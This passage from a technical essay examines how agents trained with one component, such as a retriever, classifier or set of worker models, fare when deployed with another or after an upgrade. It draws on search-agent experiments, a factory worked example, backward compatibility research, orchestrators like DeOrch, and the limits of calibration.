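The clearest case for training on the strong component comes from the same paper's two copies of Wikipedia. The incomplete copy lacked 295,331 documents that the makers of three question sets had marked as evidence. The missing documents included evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions.

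The Search-R1 agent made eight attempts at each of the 3,321 questions. All eight failed on 1,624 questions and succeeded on 831. The agent learned nothing from either group, because the algorithm learns only from differences between attempts. On the other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced whatever the successful ones had done, which was probably to guess from memory. With the other three algorithms, between 698 and 890 questions had mixed results.

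In the earlier grid, agents trained on the complete copy did better with three of the four algorithms, even when tested on the incomplete copy. When the team removed the 3,321 questions and trained again, the gap between the two agents in tests on the complete copy shrank to between 0.2 and 1.0 points. The paper's main text and appendix disagree about which of the retrained agents used which copy, but the following results hold either way. Removing the questions raised the scores of agents trained on the incomplete copy by at least 1.4 to 3.1 points, although they had over a third fewer questions to learn from. With three of the four algorithms, it lowered the scores of agents trained on the complete copy by at least 1.2 to 3.4 points.

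The same questions therefore helped when their evidence was available and hurt when it was missing. This suggests that the gap came from the training signal. If the agents had mainly become fitted to the copy they trained on, removing the questions should have left much of the gap.

Rewarding an agent for answering from memory can affect it even when the retriever stays the same. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on questions about fictional people, which no model can answer from memory. They then tested the agents on questions about real facts and on invented counterparts of those questions. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.6 on the real questions and 15.6 on the invented ones. After training, it scored 39.1 and 40.6, so the gap had closed. Training on real Wikipedia questions preserved or widened the gap.

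A component can also be too helpful in training. When Kabra and colleagues added questions that mentioned rare attributes, a single query copied from the question often found the right document. The agents stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions. Conversely, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that an agent trained on simulated search results with detail withheld learned to open full pages more often. It scored 50.3% with live search, compared with 45.6% for an agent trained on live search.

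### Weighing the two costs

Training on the strong component tends to work better when the agent can notice and repair the weak component's errors, and when those errors would make the training reward inaccurate. Training on the weak component tends to work better when its errors are harmful and the agent can't detect them, but the reward remains accurate. The table applies this rule to experiments with parsers, driving planners and search agents.

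| What the agent had in deployment | Can it notice and repair the errors? | Would they spoil the training reward? | Which training did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor part-of-speech tags instead of correct ones | hardly | no | matched, by 14.8 points |
| A real detector instead of true positions | partly | no | matched, by about a quarter of the reward |
| BM25 instead of exact E5 | often | partly | no clear difference |
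| Incomplete Wikipedia instead of complete | often | yes | strong, by up to 4.1 points |
| Four search turns instead of eight (Search-R1) | no | no | matched, by 28.5 points |

However bad the tags are, the parser's reward stays accurate because people have marked the correct links in every training sentence. The rule is still only a guess based on a handful of cases, and the answers in the middle columns are matters of judgement.

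It also doesn't settle cases where errors are both hidden and harmful to the reward. In those cases, a team can still train with the deployed component and fix the training tasks, as in the experiment that removed the unanswerable questions. Zhang and colleagues build such a filter into *SearchGym*, whose training questions come from chains of linked fictional documents. They keep a link only if at least 5 of 15 test queries retrieve the document it leads to.

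The filter must remove tasks that no policy can solve and keep those that can be solved despite the component's mistakes. If the factory dropped every casting that its classifier got wrong, the agent would train with a perfect classifier and the mismatch would return. All the castings should stay, because the agent can solve every one with a manual check. The *SearchGym* filter removes more than solvability requires, including links that a few good queries would have found, so it makes search look more reliable than it is.

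### Strong component first, deployed component afterwards

A team may be able to use both components. It could train the agent on the strong one until the agent has learned the basic skills, then on the deployed one so that the agent learns how far to trust that component's outputs.

The equation from Rad and colleagues suggests why this could work. Learning is slow when good attempts are rare, because training has little to reinforce. With the weak retriever in the earlier example, the share of careful attempts grows about 25 times faster when it is 50% than when it is 5%. Practice with the strong retriever could bring the agent to 50% sooner.

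The same equation implies that the switch can come too late. By the end of training with the 98% classifier, the factory agent hardly ever checks. If it checks 1% of castings when the 85% classifier is introduced, the factor p²(1 − p)² is over 600 times smaller than with an even mix, so the agent may take a very long time to learn that checking is now worthwhile. The team should switch classifiers while the agent still tries both actions, or make it check some castings at random.

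The evidence is indirect. In *ZeroSearch*, agents trained on search results that gradually got worse did slightly better than agents trained with a constant share of bad results. *SearchGym* starts with simple questions and adds harder ones later, which scored 52.1% on average, compared with 47.0% for a mixture throughout. But that curriculum changes the difficulty of the questions and does not change the search engine. In *Agentic-R*, the retriever improved between the agent's rounds of training, which is the opposite order to *ZeroSearch*.

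A direct test would compare three agents with the same total amount of training: one trained only on the strong component, one only on the deployed component, and one on the strong component and then the deployed one. All three would be tested with the deployed component. A fourth agent, trained on a random mixture of the two, would show whether the order matters or whether some experience with each is enough.

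## What happens when the component is replaced, even by a better one?

A team will probably replace the component its agent trained with eventually, usually with one that scores better on component-level tests. Even an upgrade can cause mismatch loss, because the loss comes from the difference between the old and new outputs. The agent's return can even fall after an upgrade if the agent has learned where the old component goes wrong.

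Suppose again that 80% of castings have thin walls, and that the classifier is right about 99% of those and 79% of the thick-walled ones. The agent can see the type of casting, so it trusts reports on thin-walled castings and checks the thick-walled ones, for a return of 0.90. The factory then buys a new classifier that is right about 96% of thin-walled castings and 99% of thick-walled ones. Average accuracy rises from 95% to 96.6%. But the agent still gives up some return to check thick-walled castings, which the classifier now rarely gets wrong, and still trusts reports on thin-walled ones, where errors are now four times as common. Its return falls to 0.78.

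After retraining, the agent would trust every report and earn 0.83. So 0.05 of the drop is mismatch loss, and the other 0.07 would remain even though the new classifier is more accurate. It would remain because the agent could pick out and check the castings that caused most of the old classifier's errors, while the new classifier errs mostly on thin-walled castings, and even there too rarely to justify checking.

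### Upgrades that bring new errors

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, observed this effect with people in the agent's role. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with recommendations from an AI system. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. The system was right 80% of the time at first, and its errors followed a pattern that the workers could learn, such as mistakes on blue squares.

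Halfway through the 150 rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. If the new version made no new errors, the teams' scores improved. If it made errors on new kinds of objects, the teams did worse than those whose system had stayed at 80%, because the workers had to relearn the pattern of errors. They eventually did, but an agent with a fixed policy would not.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. They trained pairs of models for three tasks, such as predicting deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old model and 5,000 for the new one. The new models were all better, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Adding a penalty for new errors to the training loss raised compatibility, at first with little drop in accuracy.

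Upgrading a language model can be much less disruptive. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how relevant a document is to a query. With one of the prompts, Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly, and Gemini 3.8 Flash misjudged only 2.3% of those its predecessor had judged correctly. The figure was 21.8% for going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3, which matters to teams that switch to an older model because it has become cheaper.

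Hand-written parts of a system can also be fitted to an old model. In *AstaBench* (2025), a test of AI agents for scientific research, most of the team's specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models. A simple general-purpose agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools did much better with GPT-5. The paper suggests that GPT-5 may have been tuned for this common way of working. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reported that fallback rules written for a weak model later limited a stronger one.

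Adaptation to one model often carries over to another. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a harness developed for a small Gemma model raised that model's success rate on web tasks from 46.7% to 55.6%, and raised a stronger Gemini model's from 71.1% to 81.1%. Search agents have also mostly worked well after a change of search engine.

### When retraining does not help

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies the part of the loss that remains after retraining. It defines a *self-defeating improvement* as a change that improves an upstream model by its own test but makes a downstream model worse, even after that model is retrained on the new outputs. The downstream models in the paper only make predictions, but the argument applies equally to agents.

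Let L(w, v) be the loss of downstream model w when it works with component v, and let L* be the lowest loss that any system could achieve. Let w† be the best conceivable downstream model for v, and w‡ the best one of the type the team is able to train, such as a linear classifier. Then

L(w, v) − L* = [L(w†, v) − L*] + [L(w‡, v) − L(w†, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w‡, v)]

The three brackets are the *upstream error*, the *downstream approximation error* and the *downstream estimation error*. If a better component makes the retrained system worse, at least one of these errors must have grown.

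**Upstream error** grows if the new component leaves out something the downstream task needs. This can happen when the component's own test measures the wrong thing, as average accuracy does in the factory, or concentrates on the wrong examples. For instance, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way, which would leave a downstream model with less information for identifying a dog's breed.

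**Downstream approximation error** grows if the new outputs contain the information the downstream model needs, but in a form it cannot use. In one of the paper's illustrations, a component predicts a position on a plane for each example, and a linear classifier separates two classes with a straight line. The improved component predicts the positions more accurately, but a straight line no longer separates the classes well.

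**Downstream estimation error** grows if a good downstream model exists but becomes harder to find from the available data. In another illustration, the downstream model can represent curved boundaries but has only six training examples. Improving the component makes the best boundary more complicated, and six examples are too few to learn it.

None of this is mismatch loss, because each downstream model trains with the component it will use. Wu and colleagues are comparing two cells on the diagonal of a train-by-test grid. Unless both agents have learned the best policy for their component, the difference between these cells includes the two downstream errors as well as the difference in information. Downstream error can grow even when the new component is more informative.

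A perfectly retrained agent cannot do worse after an upgrade if the old outputs are a garbling of the new ones. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies this standard to predictors that give accurate probabilities. One predictor counts as more informative than another only if it is more useful for every decision problem, so in many pairs neither is more informative. The factory's two classifiers are such a pair, since each is better on one type of casting. Accuracy ranks any two classifiers, so it is easy to mistake a trade-off for an improvement. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) describes a method for choosing a language model for each part of a system and assumes, for its analysis, that a better model in one part can only help the others.

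### Two components whose errors cancel

When a downstream model has two upstream components, replacing one with a better version can also worsen the downstream model's results, because the best version of one component depends on the other. Wu and colleagues call the part of the upstream error that this dependence causes the *upstream compatibility error*.

Suppose an agent needs the length of a casting made of two joined halves. One component measures the left half from a photograph and another measures the right half. On half of all castings, both components place the seam 2 millimetres too far to the right, so the left half comes out too long, the right half comes out too short, and the total is correct. If the factory replaces only the left component with one that places the seam correctly, the total will be 2 millimetres too short on those castings. An agent that can't tell which castings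 are affected can add 1 millimetre to every total, but then every total is wrong by 1 millimetre.

An upgrade can also make two components too similar. Suppose the factory agent receives free reports from two classifiers with independent errors, one 80% accurate and the other 85%. When the reports agree, they are right about 96% of the time, so the agent trusts them, and it checks the casting when they disagree. This earns 0.76. If an upgrade makes the weaker classifier identical to the other, its accuracy rises to 85%, but the two reports always match, so their agreement adds no information. The agent then has to check every casting, and it earns only 0.70 even after retraining.

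### An experiment with depth estimation

Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. One component of the system compares images from two cameras mounted side by side and estimates how far each point shifts between them (its *disparity*). Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so nearby objects have large disparities. A fixed program turns the estimates into a 3D point cloud, and separate detectors look for cars and pedestrians in it.

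The team trained the old component to minimise errors in depth and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The new component's average disparity error was 1.21, down from 1.28 for the old one. The team then trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each component's output. The table shows the detectors' 3D average precision, where 100 is perfect.

| Detector | With the old component | With the new component |
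|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained on nearby pedestrians only | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained on nearby pedestrians only | 44.10 | 46.14 |

The car detectors probably did worse because the upstream error was larger for most cars. With the new component, the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 further away, and most cars in the data are fairly far away. Still, the two drops are only about one point each, so differences between training runs could have contributed.

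The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new component was better. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the noisier points on distant ones made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they left distant pedestrians out of training, both designs did better with the new component than with the old one. The new component's output had therefore contained the necessary information, and the earlier loss came from a downstream error.

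Even so, the upgrade did not raise Point-RCNN's best score, which was 34.42 with the old component and 34.20 with the new one. Frustum PointNet's best score rose from 44.10 to 46.14. A team that upgrades a component may thus have to change how it trains the downstream model, not just repeat the old training on new outputs.

### Training an orchestrator on changing teams

Retraining after every upgrade is expensive, so some teams try to build agents that can work with components they were not trained with. Much of this work is on *orchestrators*, language models that divide a task among other language models, called workers. The orchestrator is the agent here, and the workers are its components.

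Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator called the Conductor. For each question, it writes up to five subtasks, assigns each to a numbered worker, and decides which earlier answers that worker may read. The Conductor learned the strengths of its particular workers. On programming problems, for example, it had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 plan the solution and GPT-5 write the final code.

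To prepare the orchestrator for other teams, Nielsen and colleagues trained it further with a random subset of the workers available for each question. They then tested it once with only the open models, which it had rarely used before, and once with only the proprietary ones. With the open models, it outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% when answer length was tightly limited. With the proprietary models, it did as well as before the extra training. But it had already worked with all of these models. Training on random subsets teaches an orchestrator to manage when familiar workers are missing, but gives it no way to learn what a new worker can do.

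### DeOrch: a planner that never sees who the workers are

Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, address that problem with a system called DeOrch. It keeps everything about individual workers out of the planner and puts it into a separate program, the matcher. For each task, the system works as follows:

1. The planner, a language model with 8 billion parameters, divides the task into subtasks without any information about the workers.
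2. The matcher estimates how likely each worker is to succeed at each subtask.
3. The matcher summarises the whole pool of workers in six numbers per subtask and gives them to the planner.
4. The planner decides how to handle each subtask, for example with a single worker, a debate or a review, and how many workers to use.
5. The matcher chooses the workers.

The matcher's estimates come from a fixed set of 55,676 test problems, or *probes*. Each worker attempts every probe once, and the matcher records a 1 for success and a 0 for failure. The estimate for worker w on subtask s is a weighted average of these results,

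u(w, s) = Σⱼ αⱼ(s) o(w, j)

where o(w, j) is the worker's result on probe j. The weights αⱼ(s) add up to 1 and are largest for the probes most similar to the subtask, with a correction so that clusters of near-identical probes do not dominate. Adding a worker therefore requires running it on the probes, but no retraining of the planner or the matcher.

One of the six numbers is the best worker's estimated chance of success. Two more are how often the best worker and a second worker each succeed on relevant probes where the other fails. Another two describe how much the rest of the pool could add. The last is how closely the probes resemble the subtask, which indicates how far to rely on the estimates. From these numbers, the planner can learn rules such as "use several workers if no single one is reliable", which still make sense after the workers change.

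Wu and Lu trained DeOrch with six workers and then replaced all of them with four new ones. They retrained Conductor on the same six workers for comparison. When the pool changed, they reused Conductor's old worker numbers for the new workers and told it there were now four. The scores are averages over eight sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and planning.

| Method | Original six workers | Four new workers |
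|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| All workers answer, one combines the answers | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Conductor | 44.0 | 40.9 |
| DeOrch | 51.5 | 50.2 |

The two simple methods did slightly better with the new workers, so the new pool was probably no weaker than the old one. But Conductor lost 3.1 points, as one would expect if it kept assigning work based on the old workers' strengths. On one set of planning puzzles, Conductor fell from 38.0 to 23.7, while DeOrch rose from 43.1 to 44.3. DeOrch lost 1.3 points overall, and its lead over having every worker answer shrank from 5.5 points to 2.7. Wu and Lu did not train either system on the new pool, so the loss caused by the mismatch is unknown. Three of the four new workers came from model families in the original pool, and the fourth came from a closely related family, which may have made the change easier.

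The ablations provide only limited evidence that the pool summary helps. Adding the six-number summary to a two-stage planner raised its score on the original pool only from 49.2 to 49.6. Rewarding the two planning stages separately raised it by another 2.3 points. A version that kept the learned division into subtasks but gave each subtask to one worker scored 50.4, close to the full system's 51.5, with less than a third as many worker calls. Dividing a task well may therefore be useful with almost any workers. But Wu and Lu did not repeat these ablations with the new pool, where the summary should matter most.

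The probes also seem to help only modestly in choosing a worker. On held-out problems from the same sources, the matcher's choice succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for always using the strongest worker. On kinds of problems the probes did not cover, the figures were 75.5% and 75.3%, while a perfect choice would have reached 87.2%. Learning from results in deployment raised the system's overall score from 51.3 to 52.9 after 15,000 tasks. Probe results also go out of date if a provider changes a model without notice, which had happened to some developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*

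*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler description of the workers, giving the orchestrator anonymous names with rankings of capability and cost. When a larger third model was added without retraining, the orchestrator's average score over seven benchmarks rose by 2.2 points. MasRouter, which learns to assign models from its pool to roles, fell by 7.8 points. AgentFlow, another trained system, gained 0.8 points, so part of E3-ORCH's improvement may come from having a stronger worker. The method also requires someone to supply accurate rankings.

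### Confidence as a signal of reliability

A component can also give a confidence score with each output to indicate how reliable that output is. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of its outputs with 90% confidence are correct.

The factory's rule of trusting a report only if it is more than 94% likely to be right then works for any calibrated classifier, provided the agent knows nothing else about the casting. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) proves more generally that calibration is often enough to estimate a decision's value correctly, even if the forecasting model is wrong in other ways.

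The rule would have protected the agent from the upgrade described earlier. Suppose both classifiers report a confidence equal to their accuracy on the type of casting being classified. With the old classifier, an agent following the rule trusts reports with 99% confidence, checks those with 79%, and earns 0.90. With the new one, it trusts every report and earns 0.83, as a retrained agent would. With the 85% classifier, it checks every casting and earns 0.70, while the old policy would earn 0.34.

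Calibration does not make a component informative, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.83 remains. If half the castings are cracked, a classifier that gives every casting a 50% chance of being cracked is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell cracked castings from sound ones. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) explains that calibrated forecasters can differ in *refinement*, which measures how informative their forecasts are.

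The confidence also has to be right for each group of cases the agent can tell apart. The old classifier would be calibrated on average if it reported 95% confidence for every casting. Under the rule, the agent would then rely on every report, including those on thick-walled castings.

Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating a component's outputs as one way to limit the harm from upgrades. Calibration helps a trained agent only if the reported confidence varied during training. An agent that always received reports with 98% confidence had no reason to learn what to do at 85%.

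### Why calibration is not enough for a sequence of decisions

Confidence describes the current report, but an agent that can wait for more evidence also needs to know how good the later reports will be. Let b be the agent's current belief about the casting, k the cost of another report, and V(b′) the best return it can expect once that report z has changed its belief to b′. Then

value of waiting = −k + Σ_z P(z | b) V(b′)

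The component's calibrated confidence gives the current belief b. The value of waiting also depends on P(z | b), the probability of each possible next report z, and on the new belief b′ after that report. Both depend on the component's error rates, so replacing the component can change the value of waiting even if the current confidence stays the same.

Suppose a report has 95% confidence, so trusting it earns 0.75 and checking earns 0.70. The agent can also order a second X-ray for 0.1. If the second report is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent of the first report's, the agent does best by ordering it, trusting the reports if they match and checking if they differ, which earns 0.81. If a new classifier makes the same error on every image of a casting, the second report adds no information, and ordering it and then trusting the result earns only 0.65. The agent should then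 trust the first report without ordering a second X-ray, even though the first report's confidence is the same and correctly calibrated in both cases.

Calibrating the second report as well does not solve this. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that the combined forecasts of several calibrated forecasters can still be interpreted in more than one way. Two reports with 90% confidence could justify near certainty, or no more than 90%, depending on whether their errors are related.

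The higher threshold at the start of the ten-step task also depends on the later reports. It is 97.3% if the agent will check all the later castings, and 97.9% if the later reports will be perfect. The difference is small here, but it means no single threshold is right for every component.

In principle, the agent has to consider every sequence of observations it might make. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) note that this is usually intractable, and that designers of medical expert systems and similar programs have instead assumed that only one more test will follow. Sometimes the agent needs to consider only a limited number of observations. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) proves, for one class of problems, that further observations eventually become worth less than the delay they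 cause. In one example, the agent can ignore everything after the eighth observation with no loss. That number should depend on how noisy the observations are, so it too may change when someone replaces the component.

### When calibration itself fails

A classifier is calibrated only for a particular mix of cases. Suppose it is calibrated in a factory where half the castings are cracked, and it reports a casting as cracked with 95% confidence. If better production methods reduce the share of cracked castings to 10%, the same report is right only about 68% of the time, even if the classifier's error rates on cracked and sound castings have not changed. Trusting it then loses 0.61 per casting on average. A new X-ray machine could also make the classifier miscalibrated by changing the images, as could an agent that requests X-rays from unusual angles.

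The factory can recalibrate the confidence scores if it has recent castings whose true condition it knows. Manual checks establish that condition, but the agent orders them mostly when confidence is low, so they provide little data on the reports it trusts. The factory would have to check a random sample of high-confidence castings as well. With 500 such checks, it could measure an accuracy near 94% with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. It would need to repeat these checks whenever the classifier, the machine or the castings changed.
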